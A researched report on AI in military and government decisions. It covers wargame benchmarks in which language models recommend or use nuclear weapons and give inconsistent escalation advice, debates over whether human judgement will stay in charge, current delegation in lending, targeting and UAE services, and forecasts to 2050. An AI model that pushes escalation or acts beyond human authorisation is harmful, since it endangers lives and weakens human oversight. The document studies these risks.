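In the benchmark, models also often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A commander who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. An armed force could make the answers more consistent by reducing the randomness in a model's settings, but that would not make them any better.

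The choice of country affected the models' answers more than the added pressure did. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a large nuclear strike clearly raised the rate for only three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues note that some differences between countries may be reasonable. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

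An earlier CSIS benchmark, described in *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, showed a different pattern across 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 questions and answers. The models were more likely to advise the United States, Britain and France to escalate than to advise Russia or China to do so. But in the nuclear benchmark, the rate of nuclear options was lowest for the United States. These findings do not contradict each other, because the tests used different models and questions, but they suggest that a bias found in one test cannot be assumed to carry over to another.

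The earlier benchmark also found large differences between models. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, reports that Llama 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 tended to escalate, while Claude, GPT, Mistral and the larger Llama 70B tended to reduce the conflict. The two Llama models thus leaned in opposite directions. All the models tested are now old, but the result is a reason for an armed force to test the exact model it plans to use.

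Neither benchmark can show that a model's advice is wrong, because experts disagree about the right answer. The multiple-choice format also excludes many options a good adviser might suggest, such as a private message to the rival. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all four subjects, the models proposed 40 alternatives, and only one included a nuclear element.

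### What causes the escalation

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A player who made a concession usually lost territory. Threats against cities earned no more than a lesser nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. The models were shown how much territory they held but not the scores.

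Some of the instructions pushed in the same direction. One scenario told both players that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) objects that such scenarios are too extreme to predict real behaviour, and that a defence ministry would presumably use better models than those Payne tested.

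The rules cannot fully explain how the models behaved, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute about alliances, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signals. This must be the only one of the 21 games without tactical nuclear use. Claude's game against itself, in a different scenario, ended after seven turns.

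Panda and Reddie blame the texts that models learn from. Classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, but much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so a model trained on public documents would learn mostly from the threats.

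League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the goals of the game matter more. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In their first wargame, AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, through a border crisis and set their own aims. The players demonstrated nuclear weapons but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided both war and demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

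Their players could also write any move they liked, whereas Payne's had to choose from a menu. With only a few runs of each version, League and Dawson could not tell whether the menu or the goal explained the difference from Payne's results. They propose an experiment that would keep one version of one model and one scenario, and vary only these two features:

- players set their own goals and write their own moves
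- players set their own goals and choose from a menu
- players receive a goal and write their own moves
- players receive a goal and choose from a menu

If nuclear use were common only when players received a goal, the goal would be the likely cause. If it were common in all four versions, the model or its training would be a better explanation. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough.

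However, repeating a test cannot show whether a model is too aggressive. League and Dawson compare it to weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where a hundred weighings give a precise but wrong answer. Researchers need something outside the model to compare it with, but they have no nuclear wars between great powers to study. When tested on historical cases, a model may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened in the game.

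If goals do cause the escalation, the danger remains, because commanders give their staffs goals all the time, and an AI system that plans an operation needs to know what the operation should achieve. An instruction such as "retake the island" is much more like Red's goal in the third game than the freedom the players had in the first. But armed forces could then address the problem themselves, by adding limits to the goal or asking for plans that leave the rival a way out, without waiting for AI companies to retrain their models.

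### Real staffs and human players

Payne's games also pitted two AI leaders against each other and tested the highest level of delegation, in which AI acts alone, while most military software informs people or recommends actions to them. Payne accepts this. He said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already shape human strategists' discussions. Panda and Reddie conclude that we can learn about models from games between them, but very little about crises in which people make the decisions.

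That objection limits what Payne's results can predict, but they are still relevant. A leader who refuses to use nuclear weapons can still receive three options that are all too forceful. Advice can also matter before a crisis reaches the leader, when staff decide whether to move missiles or put aircraft on alert. In the border incident, such smaller steps caused most of the damage.

NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame in which AI played Russia against a human team representing NATO. The designers required the AI to make one national decision each turn and weigh its aims against the risks of escalation. This wargame comes closer to a real confrontation than Payne's games do, though it tests AI as an enemy rather than an adviser.

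People also escalate in wargames. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame played by senior officials and officers, ended in general nuclear war, according to Paul Bracken, a political scientist who took part. League and Dawson warn that games encourage players to take more action than they would in real life. Part of the models' aggression may therefore come from the game format, which would affect human players too.

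For that reason, a high rate of nuclear use among models does not by itself show that AI makes war more likely. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. As Jensen and colleagues describe it, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed. That supports the concern about AI advice, but the models are old, and the experts and the models played separately. To measure how AI advice affects decisions, researchers would have to give experienced leaders the same crisis and the same few minutes to respond, with AI advice for only half of them.

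## The case that human judgement will remain in charge

A leader who takes AI advice in a crisis still has to decide what is worth going to war over. Sceptics of delegating decisions to AI on a large scale expect people to keep making such judgements, in government offices as well as in armies. Two pairs of writers, none of whom thinks AI is a fad, have made much of the sceptics' case. Avi Goldfarb, a business school professor, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, start from what AI needs to work well. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from how slowly institutions change.

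### Prediction and judgement

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using what is known to fill in missing information, so it includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting the weather. Judgement means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

Suppose software monitoring a road reports an 80% chance that a truck is carrying ammunition and a 20% chance that it is carrying food aid. One commander values destroying the ammunition at 10 and counts hitting an aid truck as a loss of 30. A strike is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so this commander orders it. A second commander counts hitting an aid truck as a loss of 50, gets −2, and lets the truck pass. Both accepted the software's estimate, and more footage of the road could not show whose values were right.

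Goldfarb and Lindsay expect such choices to multiply. Just as people want more butter when bread gets cheaper, organisations want more good data and judgement when prediction gets easier. If software picks out five hundred trucks a day instead of five, somebody has to make five hundred decisions about what is worth hitting. In a longer article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they conclude that relying on AI will make people more important in war.

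The truck example also shows a weakness in the argument. If the software's confidence rises to 95%, both commanders strike, and they would disagree only if one of them counted hitting an aid truck as a loss of more than 190. More predictions create more need for judgement, but when those predictions are more accurate, each decision can depend less on it.

In war, the enemy can reverse that effect. An army that knows its ammunition trucks are easy to find may hide the ammunition under sacks of food. The software can then identify every truck correctly while the commanders disagree as much as before. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents of AI-equipped armies to use such tricks often, to spread disinformation, and to corrupt the data the software learns from.

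Goldfarb and Lindsay's civil example is medicine. Some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, which a developer can build into the software, leaving the doctor little to add. But the right treatment for high blood pressure varies with the patient. A model might predict accurately how far a drug would reduce an 80-year-old's risk of a stroke and how often it causes dizziness. Whether to take the drug depends partly on how much that patient fears a fall, so Goldfarb and Lindsay would have a doctor see the prediction and make the decision.

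A developer who builds a treatment into a system makes one judgement that applies to every future patient. Officials did the same with Robodebt when they chose one averaging rule for every case. A system can therefore fail everywhere at once even when human judgement is in charge of it.

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks by the data available and the difficulty of the judgement:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
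|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

The risky cell matters most for systemic failure. HMRC's child benefit checks belong there, because the rule was clear but the travel records did not reliably show where families lived. A clear goal makes a task look easy to automate even when the data are bad, so the table is a better guide to where automation will work than to where organisations will try it.

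### Why AI suits offices better than battlefields

Lindsay took the argument further in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). He argued that AI has succeeded mainly in business because commercial AI relies on institutions, such as laws, technical standards and shared expectations, that keep problems stable and well defined. His example was a ride-hailing company, which could automate its routes and bills because it had standard maps and records of earlier trips, but still needed a human driver on crowded streets.

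Waymo's driverless taxis have since taken over that part as well. The example is dated, but it fits the theory fairly well, because Waymo made the problem more stable by mapping its cities in advance. Companies can extend what machines do by making tasks more stable in this way, but on a battlefield the enemy has every reason to disrupt that stability.

Lindsay also applies to war eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks that suit machine learning. These include well-defined inputs and outputs, many past examples, clear feedback, and a pattern that does not change quickly. Wars are rare and unlike one another, and the people fighting them disagree about the goal. Lindsay finds only one condition easier to meet in war, a tolerance for error, and even that disappears in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. If AI made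 war faster, as many people expect, the patterns it had learned would also go out of date sooner.

This scepticism has a precedent in the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated defence against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the project because he thought nobody could make its software reliable. The designers could not know what decoys the enemy would use, and they could not test the system under realistic conditions. Parnas pointed out that military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, with programmers flying out to ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

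Lindsay concludes that military AI will do best in the parts of war that most resemble peace, such as logistics, recruitment and medicine. He also considers it promising for censorship and surveillance, because an authoritarian government has strong institutions, plenty of data on its citizens and a clear aim. The judgements there would still be human, but very few people would make them.

The argument is weaker as a forecast of what armed forces will buy. Parnas said that some people on the missile project knew the software could not work but wanted to continue anyway, because the money might pay for good research. Lindsay expects AI to disappoint armies as earlier software did, but a bad system can do a lot of damage before they stop trusting it.

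### AI as normal technology

In civilian life, the case depends more on the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, making useful products, and getting people and organisations to use them, which is slower. In a lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan described how factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which did not work. The gains came from rearranging the factory around the assembly line, with new training and labour laws, which took 40 years.

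Adoption will probably be slowest where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) uses doctors as an example. Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but that included having it transcribe their notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people's jobs to change as institutions adopt AI, with more and more of the work being to control it.

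In their latest restatement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan still say that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. But they now add that institutions need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose, and they want societies to invest much more in resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

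Even if AI adoption is slow, delegation may not stay limited until 2050. Narayanan said in July 2026 that people will have fundamentally reorganised work a couple of decades from then, around 2046. That timing would give institutions years to adapt, but most of the change could still arrive before 2050.

The essay also does not cover military AI, where the usual checks are weaker. Sullivan (2026), writing in the newsletter *Daily Planet*, calls military AI an abnormal technology. Competition rewards armed forces for adopting it early, the harm from their experiments often falls on other people, they face no equivalent of malpractice suits, and secrecy keeps outsiders from examining the results.

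Slow adoption gives little protection against attackers either. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that people who want to misuse AI do not have to wait for large organisations to change their habits. That could push defenders to adopt AI faster than they would like. A ministry whose staff need an hour to approve a response to a cyberattack has a reason to let software respond in seconds, as West's software did in the border incident.

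### More staff, more friction

If this view is right, armies that adopt AI will need more people to work with it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect larger headquarters and better-educated staff, including junior soldiers who can tell when a prediction rests on bad data and can repair the software when conditions change. Involving more people in each decision will lead to more arguments about goals and more chances for somebody to block a plan. Responsibility could become so widely shared that nobody is really accountable. Wars might also last longer, although AI is usually expected to produce quick victories.

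The Maven cell's 20 people do not include the engineers, data specialists and contractors who keep Maven running, and the figure comes from exercises rather than a long war. The cell's small size is therefore not a fair test of whether larger staffs are needed.

The view also predicts few sudden transfers of authority. But Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that humans could be disempowered gradually, do not expect a sudden transfer either, so decades without one would fit both accounts.

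### Whether 2026 models can judge

Lindsay illustrated judgement with an umbrella. A forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether you should take an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you dislike carrying one. The example is less convincing in 2026, because an AI assistant that has read a year of your messages could predict your judgement by making a good guess at these preferences, and then tell you to take the umbrella.

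Current models also weigh outcomes when asked, as they did in the nuclear benchmark. In League and Dawson's first wargame, they even set their own aims. Their answers in the benchmark were often inconsistent, but they were still judgements, and people are inconsistent too.

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) makes a finer division that is easier to defend. It distinguishes between prediction, evaluation (assessing a case against a given standard), an organisation's judgement about which grounds matter, and authorisation (deciding that those grounds are strong enough to act on). A model can confirm that a benefit claim contains every required document without establishing that the documents prove where the family lives. It could probably also suggest better requirements, but somebody with authority over the benefit would still have to adopt them.

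AI models are still worse at open-ended work than at tasks with a checkable answer, and Kapoor and colleagues think the gap is growing. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. This result supports leaving difficult judgements to people for now, but it is a poor basis for a forecast to 2050. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

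Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasts but says governments cannot rely on it for judgement, partly because of missing data. Secrecy rules keep some information apart, and enemies fake other information. Narayanan and Kapoor make a bolder prediction in their guide, that AI will not meaningfully beat trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events. If it did, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about an important limit on AI, but Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction between prediction and judgement would still hold, because forecasting is prediction.

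### Reserved by law and by choice

Deciding whether to carry an umbrella involves one person's preferences. A decision about war involves a cabinet, an army, allies and voters who want different things, and records of their past choices don't settle how they should resolve a new dispute. This is a reason to keep people in charge even if machines are good at judgement. A model could propose a compromise, perhaps a better one than the ministers would find, but they might still reject it, and citizens might reject a government that let software choose for them.

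Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on limits to AI's power more than their talk of slow adoption suggests. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), and write in their guide that many limits on that power are, and should be, outside the system. An AI that redesigned itself would become more capable without gaining the right to authorise anything. They admit in the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

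Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of people choosing to keep a decision for themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let machines decide on a launch, now or later. Human control does not ensure a good decision, however, and the article also argues that AI makes people more likely to start such a war, through arms races, miscalculation and speed.

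Governments can also reverse a choice, or fail to carry it out, as Australia did when it changed its law on benefit penalties but not the software. Refusing to use AI has drawbacks too. People already ask chatbots about complicated tax and welfare rules, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a government that moves too slowly may lose basic functions to less accountable private companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* (2026) that many people say they oppose handing the future to AI, and that many also expect very strong forces to push towards it.

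### What would count against the view

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument would be seriously weakened if an army fighting with poor data let software change the aims or limits of its operations without anyone's approval, and did better than its rivals over several years. They would also have to explain why if headquarters staff, including contractors, shrank as armies adopted AI widely.

The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents deliver half of government services by 2028, which will be an early test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption will be slow. Success would count against their view only if the agents made decisions where errors can do serious harm, such as deciding disputed benefit claims, as well as handling routine tasks like renewing parking permits.

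Officials who kept signing decisions but stopped influencing them would be harder to notice. A ministry could look for this by comparing how often its staff change the AI's recommendation in routine and difficult cases. Staff who were exercising judgement should change it more often in the difficult cases. If they hardly ever changed it in either, while appeal judges kept overturning the difficult decisions, their authority would be only formal.

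## How much has been delegated, and what is forecast for 2050

The best measure of delegation would be how often staff change an AI system's recommendations, but hardly any government or company publishes it. They publish plans and user numbers instead, and a few firms report the share of decisions made without an employee. On that evidence, software in late 2026 decides alone in parts of lending and trading but mostly advises in armed forces. At least one government plans to delegate much more.

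| Case | Highest level of delegation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Services of the United Arab Emirates | Acts alone (planned for 2028) | Announcements |
| American AI agents for managing battles | Recommends, and perhaps acts alone (planned) | A strategy document |
| Maven, American targeting software | Recommends | User numbers and press reports from one war |
| Upstart, American consumer lending | Acts alone | Company reports on completed loans |
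| AI forecasts for traders | Informs | Statements by the sellers |

### The UAE's plan for half of government

When the United Arab Emirates announced its plan for AI agents in April 2026, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". That describes the highest level of delegation. The National reports that ministries will introduce the agents in phases and assess their performance before a wider rollout. The government will judge its departments partly by how fast they adopt AI, which gives them a reason to delegate decisions before their data are ready.

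The plan became more concrete in November, when the cabinet approved a strategy for AI agents and, two days later, the government named 17 technology partners (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). The partners are joining FedAI, a shared platform where ministries can get AI models and reuse one another's software. The strategy aims to train 80,000 federal employees, cut the time government operations take by at least half, and improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90%. It also aims to keep at least 90% of the AI systems on secure government infrastructure.

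These are all targets, and none specifies how many decisions an agent will make without anyone's approval. The accuracy target is also hard to check without knowing how many errors officials make now. News reports describe the main goal differently, some as half of government services and others as half of the government's sectors, services and processes.

What the government counts towards the target matters a great deal. Suppose a ministry runs 100 processes, of which 60 are routine, such as changing an address, and 40 require judgement, such as settling a disputed claim. The ministry could meet the target by giving agents 50 of the routine processes, which would leave every disputed claim with its staff. It could also meet the target by delegating all 40 processes that require judgement and ten routine ones, which would be far riskier.

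Outside experts expect something closer to the first version. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, says the 50% target is achievable if it includes services in which AI only assists. He thinks problems of trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Manish Ranjan, of the market research firm IDC, says the hardest part will be redesigning workflows and policies, which takes years. If they are right, the UAE could announce success in 2028 while its officials still make most of the difficult decisions.

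FedAI should save money by letting one ministry reuse another's software, but a fault in that software would then reach every ministry that had copied it. Having 17 partners reduces dependence on any one supplier only if the ministries use different ones. Mira, an AI assistant for government services due in March 2027, will be an early public test.

### The Pentagon and Maven

In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and established seven lead projects. One of them, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Depending on their design, the agents could recommend actions to officers or take some steps themselves.

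Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI. Thirty days leaves little time to learn how a new model behaves in a crisis. An armed force also could not simply rely on tests of an earlier version, because two Llama models leaned in opposite directions when CSIS tested their foreign policy advice.

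There is more evidence of actual use for Maven, targeting software first built to scan drone footage. In May 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies American forces with maps and satellite imagery, said Maven had more than 20,000 active users, over twice as many as in January. NATO bought a version that spring. In March 2026 Reuters reported that the Pentagon would make Maven a programme of record, which gives a system a more secure place in the military budget.

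These numbers measure how widely Maven is used but not how much its users delegate to it. An analyst who opens a map and an officer who approves a strike each count as one user. The claim that 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000 also leaves the amount of delegation unclear, because it does not include how often the 20 disagreed with the software.

According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, which Newsweek published in November 2026, the Maven software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran. That averages one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer to consider each target, because many teams work at the same time and staffs can prepare targets before a war starts. Officially, officers decide which of Maven's recommendations to follow. The Pentagon has not published the share of those recommendations that officers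 rejected or changed, which one would need to judge whether they had in practice delegated the choice of targets.

The AI100 panel, part of a long-running Stanford study of AI, concluded in 2026 that military AI had gone from speculation to a transformative force in active conflicts (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). That is a fair description of its spread, but it doesn't show how much decision-making has been delegated, because an army can depend heavily on software that only informs its officers.

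The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo set a goal of starting operations by 1 October 2027. How much the command delegates to AI will depend on its rules for approving attacks. Letting a drone choose its own target delegates a decision to kill, whereas letting it fly itself to an area and wait for permission to fire delegates only navigation.

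### Lending and trading

Companies have gone further in delegating decisions that are frequent, similar and easy to reverse. Upstart, an American company, uses machine learning to assess applicants for loans from its partner lenders. Its quarterly reports for 2024 and 2025 show that about nine in ten of the loans went from first enquiry to payout without any work by Upstart's staff. The model acts alone on most loans, within limits that the lenders set.

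That figure covers only loans that people received, so it does not show how many rejected applicants got a human review. Wrongly rejected applicants need that review most. The company also calculates the figure itself, though investors can hold it responsible for false statements in its reports.

Trading programs already acted alone in 2010, when they caused the Flash Crash. The newer AI systems that forecast events have less authority. In September 2026, two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to people and machines, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says that some customers use its forecasts in trading decisions, but that the effect on markets is probably still small. Mantic has also worked for the British government.

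A system's intelligence is a poor guide to how much authority it has. A trading firm, for example, may let an old and fairly simple program buy shares by itself while a person reads the forecasts of a much more capable model. The simple program has a narrow task, the firm can limit its losses, and there are years of records of what it does.

AI still has a small role in the economy as a whole. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters Todd compares had expected 4%. The 5.7% includes tasks where AI only helped, such as when a clerk asked a chatbot to improve an email and then rewrote it.

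### When machines might be able to do the work

Most forecasts about AI concern what a system can do, and far fewer concern how much is delegated to it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, distinguishes three stages. First, a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then organisations build it into their products and routines. Finally, it has measurable effects on jobs, productivity or security.

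For example, a company might build a model in 2028 that judges benefit claims as well as an experienced officer. A ministry might start using it in 2033, and the number of officers might begin to fall in 2038. A computer scientist who had predicted 2028 and an economist who had predicted 2038 would both have been right, because they were predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues think many apparent disagreements about AI are of this kind, although experts also disagree when they use the same definitions and data.

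The largest surveys of AI researchers ask about the first stage. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asks when all occupations will be fully automatable. The typical answers have moved much closer:

| Survey | Every task | All occupations |
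|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the 2023 results, which come from 2,778 researchers. Those researchers also gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027. AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the 2024 results, reports that about 10% of the invited researchers replied, which left 1,580 usable answers. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

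The two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, yet the researchers put the second date 56 years after the first. The definition in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) concerns whether people could build machines to do the work, whether or not anyone used them. Sarma and colleagues' explanation for such a gap, that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, therefore does not apply here. Both columns forecast capability, and the difference between them shows how strongly the wording of a question affects the answer.

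Users of Metaculus, a website where people make and score forecasts, give an earlier date. In 2020, their median forecast for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work at a human level, was about 2070. By early 2026 it was about 2033. Their date is earlier than the surveys' partly because Metaculus has to choose a checkable test, and such tests tend to be easier to pass than "every task".

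Another method is to measure performance on real work and extend the trend. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make over 60,000 assessments of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the leading models will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

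The difference between the two ends of that range matters to a ministry deciding whether to delegate. The benefits service in the earlier example makes 100,000 decisions a month, and its appeals team can correct 5,000 mistakes. If every failure by the model were a wrong decision, a 97% success rate would produce 3,000 mistakes a month, the same number as the human officers made. An 88% success rate would produce 12,000, more than twice as many as the appeals team could correct.

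### How far delegation might lag behind

Even with better models, delegation can lag because a government may have to change its laws, connect old databases and decide who compensates people for mistakes. The slow electrification of factories suggests a lag of 20 to 40 years, but Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will take as long. Companies can deliver software over the internet, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and capable AI systems might help organisations with their own installation.

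The outlook for 2050 depends more on the length of this delay than on exactly when machines become capable. If machines can do every task by 2042, as the latest survey suggests, and institutions take 20 to 40 years to adapt, the full effect would arrive between 2062 and 2082. If institutions take five years, it would arrive in 2047. If the researchers are too cautious and machines reach that level in 2032, the full effect would still come after 2050 with the long delay, between 2052 and 2072, but would come in 2037 with the short one.

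This calculation concerns the end of the process, and much delegation could happen earlier. Banks let machines approve loans before machines could do every task. The delay may also be shorter in war, because a commander who expects the enemy to use faster software has less time to reorganise a headquarters around such software.

Governments can delegate decisions to systems that aren't capable of making them well. In the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government let software calculate debts by an unreliable method. A ministry may adopt a weak system because it is cheap, a minister has promised it, or nobody has measured its errors. The lag that sceptics expect will make premature delegation less likely only if institutions use the time for testing.

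### Forecasts of who will decide

Few studies directly address whether people will control decisions in the future. The best known is by the Pew Research Center and Elon University, which questioned 540 technology experts in summer 2022 and published the results in February 2023. They asked whether, by 2035, companies and others would design AI so that people could easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the respondents, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

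This forecast about delegation has several limits. The experts were not a random sample, and they answered before the release of ChatGPT. The question also covers everyday matters such as what people see online, so a "no" is not a prediction that AI will run welfare offices or armies. And AI could be hard for an ordinary person to control even if a government or company controls it firmly.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys specialists and members of the public about AI, asks a narrower question, and researchers will be able to check the answers. Portfolio reports that the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. If the experts are right, AI use will grow quickly from its present level, but their forecast doesn't cover whether people or AI will make the decisions.

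Official studies of the future mostly avoid giving a single forecast. ODNI's *Global Trends 2040* (2021), from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, describes five possible worlds. The National Intelligence Council, the group of analysts who wrote it, says the report is meant to help people prepare for a range of futures and is not a specific prediction. The Council does expect AI to give strong advantages to countries that use it in their armed forces, as quoted in Inside Defense's *New intel report sees 'global trends' impacting potential conflicts*. It also thinks rivals will probably develop techniques to confuse AI decision-making.

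*The Future of the Battlefield*, a supporting paper from the National Intelligence Council, describes AI both as a tool for human decision-makers and as a "decisionmaking engine itself". According to the paper, weapons could choose and attack targets on their own by 2040, because some countries may not care about keeping a human in the loop. In the confusion of combat, such weapons might shut down, stray or attack their own side. The paper gives no probabilities for these outcomes.

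The UK Ministry of Defence takes a similar approach in *Global Strategic Trends: Out to 2055* (2024), one of the few official studies that look beyond 2050. The study describes several possible worlds so that planners can test their policies against more than one. A country could use such a study to examine whether its army would still function if its AI systems failed, but not to estimate how likely that failure is.

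SCSP (2024), an American think tank on technology and security, makes a much bolder claim in a paper about the years 2035 to 2050. It argues that if people build machines that can outperform them at every task, machines will lead all decisions, including those about war. SCSP gives no reason why a cabinet would surrender its authority to a machine simply because the machine was better at the work, and the sceptics' main argument is that it would not. SCSP also says researchers saw a 50% chance of such machines by 2040, but in the survey it quotes, that date moved 13 years, from 2060 to 2047.

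Official publications occasionally include numerical forecasts. A report posted on the US Department of Defense's website gives a 71% to 85% chance that closer integration of people and machines will fundamentally reshape warfare between 2030 and 2040. The forecast is imprecise because two historians could study the same war in 2040 and disagree about whether warfare had been "fundamentally" reshaped. It also covers command, training and supplies together, so it could come true without any increase in the number of decisions that machines make alone.

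### Which sectors experts consider most exposed

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 which of 14 sectors were most vulnerable to 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

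In national security, the experts worried most about weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous AI capabilities, and in the information sector, about disinformation and the loss of privacy. They rated finance as especially vulnerable to fraud, weak AI security and failures of AI systems. They also rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance on AI. These ratings cover all kinds of AI risk, including some that don't depend on delegation. For example, an enemy's cyberattack can harm a ministry that has delegated nothing.

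Of the study's 24 risks, "overreliance and unsafe use" is the closest to delegation. It ranked eighth when all the experts chose their three main concerns, but twentieth when specialists rated the severity of each risk. One possible reason is that overreliance usually causes harm through something else, such as a faulty update or a false alarm, and specialists rating each risk separately may attribute most of the harm to that other cause.

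Foreign policy experts are pessimistic about the institutions meant to manage these risks. In July 2026 CFR, an American foreign policy institute, published a survey of 350 of them about the world in 2035. They disagreed about most things, but almost all thought that governments were failing to keep pace with AI and that AI companies were already gaining power relative to the public sector.

### How good the forecasts have been

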